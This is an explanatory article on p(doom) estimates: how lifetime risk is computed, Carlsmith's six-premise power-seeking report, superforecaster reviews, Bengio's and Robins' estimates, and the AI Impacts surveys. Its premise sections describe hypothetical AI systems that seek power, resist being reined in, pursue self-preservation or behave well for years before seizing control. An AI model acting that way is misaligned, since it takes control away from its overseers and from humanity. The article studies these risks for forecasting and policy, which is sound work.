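# Estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a lifetime, and the argument that errors cost more as systems grow more capable

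## What a p(doom) figure claims, and how yearly risk adds up over a lifetime

P(doom) is a person's subjective probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. Researchers, company heads and journalists have published figures that range from zero to more than 99%. A related argument is that an error engineers ignore in a weak system will do more damage when it recurs in a more capable one, so a failure or near miss today is an early warning of how a worse failure could happen later.

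The term p(doom) was in use by May 2009, when Tim Tyler, a programmer, used it sceptically in a comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. He wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suspected that frightening an audience was good marketing. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of estimating p(doom), the term stayed an inside joke until 2023, when researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of AI. That year OpenAI also released its model GPT-4, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, began to warn about AI in public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026 among people who had only just learned that AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction.

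### A degree of belief

A p(doom) figure is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly a person believes something. We can't test it by repeated trials, as we could the chance of rolling a six, because we can't rerun the 21st century. People usually make a subjective probability concrete with betting odds. Someone whose probability is 10% should regard odds of nine to one as fair, although nobody could collect on a bet that humanity goes extinct. Subjective probabilities must still follow the rules of probability. A person who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance by 2050 cannot give the same catastrophe 5% by 2100, because the second period includes the first.

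Forecasts on everyday questions can also be checked against outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about ten of every hundred events given a 10% chance should happen. Superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions, earned their name through tests of this sort. Nobody has or could build such a record on existential catastrophes.

Cosmos Institute, which is sceptical of p(doom) figures, contrasts them with a calculation from three and a half centuries ago that anyone could repeat with the same sums and sources. It also objects to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's figure of 0%, since nobody can rule out an event whose conditions have never existed. Grey and Segerie (2025) are much more worried about AI, but in their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* they concede the sceptics' main point that there is no standard method and that each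 figure reflects one person's judgement about timing, technical difficulty and how well governments will cope. They still think the figures are useful for setting priorities.

A reader commenting on *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) argued that a p(doom) figure conveys almost no information, because a guess that may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction covers practically everything. Another reader replied that the factor should be applied to the odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so ten times higher is 10 to 9, or about 53%, and ten times lower is 1 to 90, or about 1%. The arithmetic seems right, and the resulting range is very wide, but it still excludes the estimate of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who put the risk below 0.01%. Some people who give figures also describe them as very uncertain. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind,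 said in 2011 that the chance was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. Axios suggests that inside a laboratory, a 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Outsiders hear it as they would a failure rate for an aircraft.

### Outcome, cause, horizon and conditions

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King complains that people use the term to mean different things when they argue about it. His examples include the probability that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, the probability that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the probability that everyone dies shortly after somebody builds a sufficiently advanced system. A figure has a definite meaning only if it specifies the outcome, the cause, the horizon (the period it covers) and the conditions it assumes.

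Estimates of p(doom) differ in which outcomes they count. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, say that individual estimates typically refer to human extinction within the 21st century. Grey and Segerie also include permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation. The choice of definition can change the figure greatly. A commenter on King's post imagines two people who both expect AI to take control away from humanity but doubt that it will kill everyone. One reports 90%, counting loss of control as doom, and the other reports 5%, counting only extinction, so they wrongly conclude that they disagree about the future.

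Two other outcomes come up often. An AI takeover is a state in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens and humans cannot stop them. It need not involve hostility or violence. Growiec and Prettner point out that people might hand over decisions bit by bit because doing so is cheaper and their competitors are doing it too. A global catastrophe, in the forecasting studies, is an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within about five years. Humanity could recover from that, so a probability of global catastrophe is not a p(doom) and will usually be higher.

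The cause matters because "AI" covers several routes to catastrophe. Terrorists might use a model to design a pathogen, or a model might escape its developers' control, and Axios calls "doom" a catch-all for such paths. Bengio's 2023 figure of about 20% covered both humans turning the technology against humanity and the AI doing so itself. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, asks a narrower question that specifies the outcome, cause and horizon. It gives a chance above 10% that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. One of King's commenters was unsure whether to include nuclear war and pandemics in his own number, since AI might speed them up or prevent them.

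Many people give an estimate without a time horizon. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, published on the website If Anyone Builds It as a companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, collects statements by well-known scientists and engineers, and their estimates rarely cover the same period. Legg's covered the first year after something like human-level AI. Emad Mostaque, who founded the company Stability AI, gave 50% over "an undefined time period". Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built, whenever that happens, and a 46% chance that humanity's future is irreversibly damaged in the same period.

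Christiano's figures are also conditional estimates, probabilities that assume something else happens first. The usual condition is the building of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Call that event S. The rule connecting a conditional estimate to an overall one is

P(doom) = P(S) × P(doom if S) + P(not S) × P(doom if not S).

Someone who sees a 60% chance of superintelligence this century, a 50% chance of doom if it arrives, and negligible risk from less capable systems has an overall p(doom) of 30%. The 50% and 30% figures express the same view, with and without the assumption that superintelligence arrives.

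A p(doom) figure also depends on what the forecaster assumes people will do about the danger. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI in the 21st century, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) notes that he had already allowed for serious efforts to prevent it. His figure would have been higher without them. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to single figures on related grounds. One person may report a high p(doom) because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it could but won't. If listeners assume the first meaning when most speakers intend the second, a preventable disaster starts to look inevitable.

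Public lists of p(doom) figures usually print a name and a percentage, with any qualifications in the notes. One such list gives 50% for Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a British government AI institute, but his figure assumes that somebody creates superintelligence. The list gives more than 10% for Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, and he meant human extinction within the next decade. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9% covers the next hundred years. The percentages alone don't show how much Irving and Hubinger disagree, or whether they do. If Irving thought superintelligence had a one-in-five chance of arriving within ten years, his figure for the decade would be about 10%.

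Lists of p(doom) figures differ on Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In 2022 he considered a world in which transformative AI, a system able to change society as much as the industrial revolution did, arrives very soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that world below 10% or above 90%. He was describing how confident a reasonable person could be, but his remark is recorded in one list as a p(doom) of "10-90%". The list in Grey and Segerie gives his figure as 50%.

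### Personal impressions, adjusted figures and averages

Even with all four things fixed, one person can honestly hold two different estimates. Hinton is the clearest case. In March 2023, a CBS interviewer asked him for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* records that he joked it was between 0 and 100%, and would say only that it was "not inconceivable". In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, a research group that tests AI systems, he said he personally put the existential threat above 50%. He didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower, and 10 to 20% seemed plausible to him once he took into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

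Hinton's 50% is an independent impression, based on how he himself sees the arguments. His 10–20% is an all-things-considered figure, which allows for the possibility that he is wrong and his colleagues are right. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes the 50% and Grey and Segerie list the 10–20%, so a reader who sees only one of them gets a rather different idea of his view. Sources also differ on which outcome the 10–20% refers to. Axios attaches it to extinction, whereas TechSpot, reporting a 2025 television interview, attaches it to AI eventually taking control away from humans.

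The adjusted figure is probably the better guide for a decision, but averaging many adjusted figures causes a problem. Each one already includes a share of what everyone else thinks, so averaging them counts the common opinion repeatedly and gives less weight to independent reasoning.

A few very high answers can pull the mean of a survey well above its median. If nine people answer 2% and a tenth answers 90%, the mean (the sum of the answers divided by their number) is 10.8%, while the median (the middle answer when they are sorted) is 2%. Both figures are correct, but a headline reading "experts see an 11% risk" would not describe the view of any of the ten. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers was skewed in the same way, with a mean of 14.4% and a median of 5%.

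### From annual risk to lifetime risk

Hardly any study estimates the risk over a lifetime. The closest periods in use are "by 2100" and "within the next 100 years". A child born in 2026 turns 74 in 2100, so the first period is a little shorter than an 80-year life and the second is longer. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave something close to a lifetime estimate in 2023, when an interviewer asked for the probability that she would die from AI before 2100. She said, off the top of her head, 20% "or something". That differs from a p(doom) because a person can die in a disaster that humanity survives.

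Getting from a figure for a few years to one for a lifetime takes a formula. Let h₁ be the annual risk in the first year, meaning the chance that the catastrophe happens in that year, and h₂ the annual risk in the second year if it did not happen in the first, and so on. Humanity gets through the first year with probability 1 − h₁, and through the first two with probability (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂). The chance that the catastrophe happens at some point in n years is whatever remains:

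P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

The formula holds for any pattern of risk. Everything depends on what one believes about the h's, as three cases show.

The simplest assumption is that the risk is the same every year. Suppose the chance of catastrophe over ten years is 10%, and call the yearly risk h. Then (1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.9, which makes h about 1.05%. The chance of getting through eighty years, or eight such decades, is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the lifetime risk is 57%. (Multiplying 10% by eight would give 80%, which is too high because it counts catastrophes in later decades even when one has already happened.) The result depends noticeably on the period used to stand in for a lifetime, since the same yearly risk gives 54% by 2100 and 65% over a hundred years.

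Constant risk is a suitable assumption for asteroids, which arrive at about the same rate each century. McAleese calls this kind of danger a state risk, using a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk accumulates for as long as people remain exposed to it, while a step risk spikes at one dangerous event and then stops. McAleese classes superintelligence as a step risk because it would either cause the catastrophe soon after it arrives or turn out to share human goals, in which case it would be no threat itself and would be powerful enough to remove the other threats.

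Suppose all the risk comes from the arrival of superintelligence, which has a 30% chance of happening within 10 years and a 90% chance within 80. If its arrival brings a 20% chance of catastrophe, the ten-year risk is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, and the lifetime risk is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. The total can never pass 20%, however long the horizon. Assuming constant risk and extrapolating from the 6% would give 39% over 80 years, more than double the correct 18%.

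In the third case risk rises and then falls, perhaps because systems grow dangerous faster than people learn to control them and the learning later catches up. If the risk in each successive decade, given no catastrophe in the earlier ones, is 1%, 5%, 10%, 5%, 2%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%, the 80-year total is 23%. If the first decade's risk is still 1% but the danger fades early, with 1%, 0.5% and 0.2% in the next three decades and 0.1% in each of the last four, the total is 3%. The lifetime figures differ by a factor of more than seven even though the first decade's risk is the same. If the present decade is the worst, at 10%, followed by 5%, 2%, 1% and then 0.5% in each of the remaining four, the total is 19%, a third of what constant risk gave from the same starting point.

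| How the risk is spread | First 10 years | 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, about 1.05% a year | 10% | 57% |
| All at the arrival of superintelligence | 6% | 18% |
| Rising to a peak in the third decade, then falling | 1% | 23% |
| Low from the start and fading | 1% | 3% |
| Highest in the first decade, then falling | 10% | 19% |

The only thing a near-term figure guarantees about the lifetime figure, for the same outcome and cause, is a floor.

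Under the arrival model, someone can consistently believe that catastrophe is very unlikely in the next ten years but more likely than not in their daughter's lifetime, if they think superintelligence is probably far off but would be extremely dangerous. Suppose they give it a 5% chance of arriving within ten years and a 90% chance within eighty, with a 60% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Their chance of catastrophe is then 3% over ten years and 54% over eighty. Two people can also agree about the next decade and disagree about a lifetime. Both might give 6% for the decade, one from a 30% chance of arrival and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, the other from 10% and 60%. If both put the chance of arrival within eighty years at 90%, their lifetime figures are 18% and 54%, because they disagree about how hard a superintelligence would be to control.

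Published forecasts of AI's arrival spread over decades in this way. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. With the invented 20% conditional risk, the cumulative risk would be 5% by 2027, 10% by 2034 and 15% by 2045. These are not Alexander's own risk estimates, and his milestone falls well short of superintelligence, but they show how much a p(doom) can depend on beliefs about dates.

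Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It keeps the conditional risk at 20% whenever superintelligence arrives, although safety research might make a later arrival safer. McAleese guessed that a system built in 2022 would carry a 50% risk and that each further year of research would lower the risk by about one percentage point, to 40% in 2032 and 10% in 2062. He called these numbers very uncertain. The model also assumes that the danger ends soon after arrival, but Growiec and Prettner describe cases in which an AI takes control and extinction follows only later, by accident or because the AI gains some new ability. In those cases, the annual risk of doom stays above zero for years after the takeover if doom means only extinction, but if doom includes loss of control, it has already happened.

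Good news also changes the estimate differently under the two models. If ten years pass without a superintelligence, the person with the 20% conditional risk should estimate about a 17% risk over the remaining seventy years, barely below the original 18%, because the dangerous step is still untested. If a superintelligence had instead arrived in the eighth year and behaved well, that person's estimate would drop close to zero. Someone who believed in a constant risk of 1.05% a year would still estimate a 52% chance over the remaining seventy years in either case.

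## Joe Carlsmith's six premises and other estimates built by multiplication

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joe Carlsmith made public in April 2021 while he was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, assigns a probability to each of six premises and multiplies them. A simpler estimate multiplies only two probabilities, the chance of superintelligence and the chance of doom if it arrives. Carlsmith chose 2070 as the horizon because he and many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether the claims come true.

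The report covers less than p(doom) usually does, because it leaves out people misusing AI and failures in which no system seeks power. Carlsmith considers only what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to represent what they would gain from power over people. Power helps with almost any objective, so he worries that an APS system with the wrong objectives would have a reason to take power and to resist anyone who tried to take it back.

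Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%. This is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which the report doesn't defend, and he invites readers to substitute theirs.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%. The other 20% is mainly for worlds in which collections of specialised tools do the same jobs.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy: 40%. Carlsmith thinks a perfectly aligned system would be very hard to make. A system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets might not be, and ordinary testing should expose many problems.
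4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He expects smaller failures first, so this premise requires people to have responded to them badly.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity: 40%.
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

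The six numbers multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit the premises, for example if somebody builds an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive.

His 40% for the fifth premise reflects a good chance of recovering from a serious failure. Companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws or ban some systems, much as nuclear accidents led countries to build fewer reactors. But capabilities might rise too fast for anyone to learn from the failures, careful developers might lose out to careless ones, and a misaligned system might behave well for years until seizing power was worth the risk.

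Carlsmith didn't put much trust in the overall probability. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also suspected that detailed visions of the future like his usually turn out wrong, and he pointed out that the people he talked to most about AI risk already worried about it.

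In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. He said his probabilities for the premises had shifted, but he didn't give the new ones or his reasons. Faster progress in AI can't explain the whole change within the six-premise chain, because even if the first two premises were certain, his original probabilities for the other four would give only 9.9%. He must also have raised his probability for one of the later premises or for routes to catastrophe outside the chain.

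### Superforecasters answer the same questions

Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review the report and make their own forecasts. Twenty-one of them answered separately in September 2022, and the company labelled ten of them AI experts. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where the group could challenge each other's views and other superforecasters could join in. After a final round of updates in May 2023, it took the median of everyone's last forecast on each question. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

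| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
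| 6. An existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They thought powerful planning systems were more likely to arrive, more likely to attract builders and harder to make safe. The two products are still close after the fourth premise. Carlsmith's estimates imply a 13.5% chance that misaligned AI would do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and the superforecasters' imply 10.4%.

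Most of the gap comes from the fifth premise, that damage on this scale would grow into the disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith gave this a 40% chance, eight times the superforecasters' 5%. His answers were also 2.6 times theirs on the fourth premise and 2.4 times on the sixth. These three differences multiply to a factor of about 49. The superforecasters gave higher answers on the first three premises, which halves that factor and leaves Carlsmith's product about 25 times theirs.

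The sixth premise is that permanent rule by AI systems would be a catastrophe. Unlike the other premises, it depends partly on what one thinks makes a future good, and Carlsmith saw no special reason to defer to forecasters on ethics. Without this premise, his estimate and theirs differ by about a factor of ten.

When asked for the overall probability directly, the superforecasters gave 1%, five times the product of their medians. In supplementary questions, they gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at everything, would exist by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Those two answers imply at least a 2.4% chance of catastrophe by 2200, which is compatible with 1% by 2070. Their 40% for AGI is harder to reconcile with the 80% they gave for APS systems by the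 same date. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith wondered whether they differed enough to explain the gap.

Carlsmith moved his estimate a little towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments had mostly failed to persuade him, and he doubted that a good record on short-term questions was strong evidence of accuracy about 2070. He had also already allowed for such disagreement in his own estimate. Still, he admitted that if high answers from the group would have made him more worried, low ones should make him less worried. He also thought good forecasters might be better than others at weighing familiar considerations, even if their written arguments didn't show it.

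### Toby Ord's one in ten and Yoshua Bengio's 20%

Ord's 10% for the century comes from a much shorter calculation. In his 2020 book, he started from what he took to be the general expert view, that AI had about an even chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a hundred years. His 10% total therefore implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. Carlsmith's comparable figure, which assumes that APS systems become feasible by 2070, is 7.9%. Ord gave general reasons for worry, chiefly that it might be hard to give such systems human values, but he didn't divide the one in five into further steps.

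Bengio's 20% estimate also combines probabilities, but over a shorter period. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes his tentative wording from 2023: "I got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". One input was a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade. If the catastrophe requires AI to reach that level, his remaining inputs must multiply to about 40%.

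Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, laid out the steps he wanted experts to estimate. A is the probability that within ten years people know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company could afford. B is the chance that, if so, somebody deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic. C is the chance that somebody gives it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself. D is the chance that existing defences protect us if B or C happens. The risk is then

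P = A × [1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)] × (1 − D).

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent once A is true. Suppose A, B and D are each 50% and C is 60%. The chance of B or C is then 80%, and the total is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%. Bengio didn't publish these values, which are just one set that gives his answer. Without the misaligned AI in C, the total would be 12.5%. Carlsmith's chain has no branch like this, and it excludes B.

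Bengio's scheme also assumes no relevant change in regulation, whereas Ord's estimate allows for serious efforts to reduce the danger, so Ord's 10% and the result of Bengio's formula could both be right. Bengio has continued to warn about the possibility described in C. Fortune quotes him as saying that machines much smarter than people, with their own preservation goals, would be like a competitor to humanity.

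### Liam Robins' 2.76%, 3.38% and 17.42%

Liam Robins, a blogger who also posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, has published three estimates using the same framework, so readers can see what changed between them. He started with a list of eleven claims from Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI doom. Shapira says anyone who rejects the prediction of doom must accept at least one of these claims, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that intelligence brings moral goodness. Robins assigned a probability to each claim he could quantify and combined the probabilities in a flowchart.

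In June 2025 the flowchart gave 30.63%. This seemed far too high to Robins, so he multiplied it by 0.75 because past prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried too. Together these adjustments multiplied the figure by 0.09, giving 2.76% by 2040. Shapira's show notes, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, date the post to 12 June and its last update to 23 June. By then Robins had halved the chance that AI won't try to conquer the universe, from 50% to 25%, which raised the flowchart's result to 37.5%. Multiplying by the same 0.09 gave 3.38%. During the debate that July, his estimate rose from about 3% to 8%.

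The next figure came in August 2026, when Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, changed three of the claims:

| Claim that would prevent doom | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon (by 2040) | 15% | 5% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| People will spot and stop a misaligned AGI | 20% | 30% |

The first two changes raise the risk, while the third lowers it because Robins thought recent incidents had made developers and governments pay attention. The flowchart's estimate rose by just under five percentage points, to 42.2%.

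The final figure rose fivefold because he changed how he adjusted the flowchart's result. He dropped two of the three discounts because he now thought that most earlier prophets of doom had been cranks with little understanding of the science, and that developers could see a danger and carry on anyway. He replaced the third discount with a weighted average, putting 60% on the superforecasters' 0.88% and 40% on his own 42.2%. His old method would have given 3.8% with his new views, while his new method would have given 15.5% with his old views. So about 12 of the 14 percentage points came from the change in method and only about 2 from his new views on the separate claims.

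Both methods have weaknesses. Robins called the original discounts Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, and he multiplied the probability. Multiplying the odds raises the 2025 result from 3.38% to 5.1%. The weighted average has the opposite weakness, because the higher number dominates it. If the superforecasters had said zero, Robins would still have arrived at 16.9%. He acknowledged that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale instead. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, with the same 60% weight, gives 4.9%. The superforecasters' 0.88% is also for an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050, so their estimate for doom itself should be lower.

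Robins wrote that he wasn't especially confident in the result and that the 60% was largely arbitrary. The two decimal places in his title come from the arithmetic and don't indicate how much he knows.

### Problems with multiplying premises

Small changes to the probability of each premise can change the final estimate a lot. If Carlsmith had given the first five premises probabilities ten points higher and the sixth 99%, he would have got 12.5% instead of 5.1%. If he had put all six ten points lower, he would have got 1.6%. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of strong incentives is 70%, 80% or 90%, so ten points either way is a modest allowance for uncertainty, yet it produces a roughly eightfold range.

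Multiplying the premises' probabilities also covers only one route to catastrophe. Power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false, so Carlsmith describes estimates built on them as lower bounds. The extra percentage point or two he adds is his guess at the probability of the scenarios they miss. Getting an overall p(doom) from his report would also require adding the risk from misuse and other failures, which he set aside without estimating.

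Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a related mistake the multiple stage fallacy. People find it hard to fully imagine that all the earlier premises have come true, so they give the later ones roughly the same probabilities they would have given them anyway. Suppose someone thinks each of six premises is 70% likely on its own. Multiplying gives 12%. But if the first premise is true, the others may be much more likely, and if each of them rises to 90%, the product is 41%. People may also be reluctant to call anything nearly certain. A forecaster who never goes above 90% will get at most 35% from ten steps and 12% from twenty, even if every step is practically guaranteed.

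This bias may explain why the superforecasters' direct answer was 1% while their six medians multiply to 0.2%. But the product of medians can also differ from the median of individual products. In the first round, about a dozen of the 21 gave the product of their own six answers, give or take rounding, as their overall figure. Yet the six medians multiply to 0.9%, higher than the median overall figure of 0.3%. Comparing one person's answers avoids this problem. One of the AI experts gave six probabilities that multiply to 0.4% and then put the overall risk at 15%. Either that expert saw other routes to catastrophe or the six answers didn't express what the expert believed.

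In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argues that the report should focus on how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than on how it might avoid a catastrophe. He suspects that the report's framing lowers everyone's estimates. If reaching safety takes four steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of getting there is only 41%. Multiplication makes the future look worse here because every step is something that must go right. The remaining 59% isn't a p(doom), though, because humanity could fail to reach safety by 2070 without suffering a catastrophe by then.

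Carlsmith tried to check for some of these effects by restating the argument. A version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, gives a 4.6% chance of catastrophe, and versions worded in terms of avoiding catastrophe give about a 95% chance of avoiding it. He doubted that this removed much bias, because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied to the multiple-stage objection by saying that leaving a claim whole, instead of splitting it into steps, can hide how many conditions it depends on. His three-premise version, for example, drops the premise about incentives, so its 35% for the difficulty of building safe systems has to cover both worlds with strong incentives and worlds without them. Given his other answers, this implies a 15% chance that safe systems are difficult to build where incentives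 are weak, a number he never states. Ord's one in five must contain many more unstated judgements of this kind.

The multiplied total is probably the least useful part of Carlsmith's report. The separate premises are more useful because critics can say which ones they reject. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) maps its own claims onto his premises and examines the evidence for some of them. Replacing Carlsmith's answer to the fifth premise with the superforecasters' 5% lowers his total from 5.1% to 0.6%, while using his answers to the fifth and sixth raises theirs from 0.2% to 4%. More agreement about when powerful AI will arrive would hardly bring the totals closer, since the superforecasters already think its arrival more likely than he did. They and Carlsmith would need to agree on whether people could regain control after AI systems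 had done a trillion dollars of damage, and whether losing control for good would be a catastrophe.

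## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

Carlsmith, Bengio and Robins each published some of the reasoning behind their numbers, while surveys collect many more numbers with much less reasoning. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and Katja Grace led each survey. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance when asked a question that covered other outcomes besides human extinction, and many gave far more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines reported this result as a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

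### The 2023 survey

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 didn't work. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, according to Grace's reply to critics of the surveys in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In a pilot, people replied more often when offered $50, so the surveyors offered it to everyone. They got 2,778 replies, or 15% of the working addresses.

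Each respondent saw one of three questions, picked at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and the time limit.

| Cause in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
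| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Published accounts report a median of 5% and a mean of either 14.4% or 16.2%. Both means are correct, because 14.4% applies with the hundred-year limit and 16.2% without it.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point. HLMI means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave the extremely bad category, which had human extinction as its example, a median of 5% and a mean of 9%.

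The mean estimate was lower when respondents assumed that machines that capable will exist (9%) than when they did not (16.2%). If such machines are the main source of danger, the assumption should raise estimates or leave them unchanged. The format may explain part of the gap, since someone who also has to assign probabilities to good and middling outcomes might be less willing to put 50% on the worst one.

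### What the hundred-year limit changes

The mean estimate with the hundred-year limit is 1.8 percentage points lower than the mean without it. Different people answered the two questions, so a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

At face value, the two means put about nine-tenths of the danger within the next century. A constant yearly risk that added up to 14.4% over one century would instead reach 27% over two and keep rising towards certainty. The answers look more like the arrival model, in which the danger comes from a single event. The respondents' combined forecast also gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047, well within the 100-year limit.

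However, when Grace and colleagues asked about occupations instead of tasks, the combined forecast did not reach a 50% chance of machines being able to do every human occupation until 2116. If that is the dangerous step, limiting the question to the years up to 2123 should have lowered the risk estimates much more than it did.

Alternatively, respondents may have paid little attention to the time period. They might picture the next few decades even when the question has no time limit, and so give the same round number as they would for "100 years". No respondent saw both wordings, so the data can't distinguish people who expect the danger soon from people who ignored the dates.

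The mean of 14.4% implies a risk of about 12% over an eighty-year lifetime if the risk is spread evenly over the century, and nearly 14.4% if most of it comes around 2050. The surveyors didn't ask about the next ten years, and the mean implies almost nothing about that period.

Changing the cause named in the question affected the answers more than changing the period. Loss of control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet its mean estimate was three points higher and its median was twice as high. The 2022 survey had the same reversal, with means of 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for AI advances in general, so it probably isn't a fluke. The question about losing control describes a scenario people can imagine, and some may have read it as asking how likely extinction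 is *if* nobody can control AI.

### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. The surveyors wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. They got 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The response rate in 2023 was 14%, and both rates include failed addresses in the total.

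On the general question, which has no time limit, the mean was 18.3% and the median 10%. Combining all three wordings gives 1,489 answers with a mean of 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. These shares agree with the quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% that the commentator Richard Hanania quotes. He sets the quartiles beside an older chart of estimates for 2100, but they shouldn't be read as forecasts for that year because the general question has no end date.

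Hanania concluded from the spread of estimates that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction justify much the same policy, which is to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude. The reader seems right about those two estimates, but people who put the chance at 1% and at 25% could reasonably disagree about how much growth or medical progress to give up for safety.

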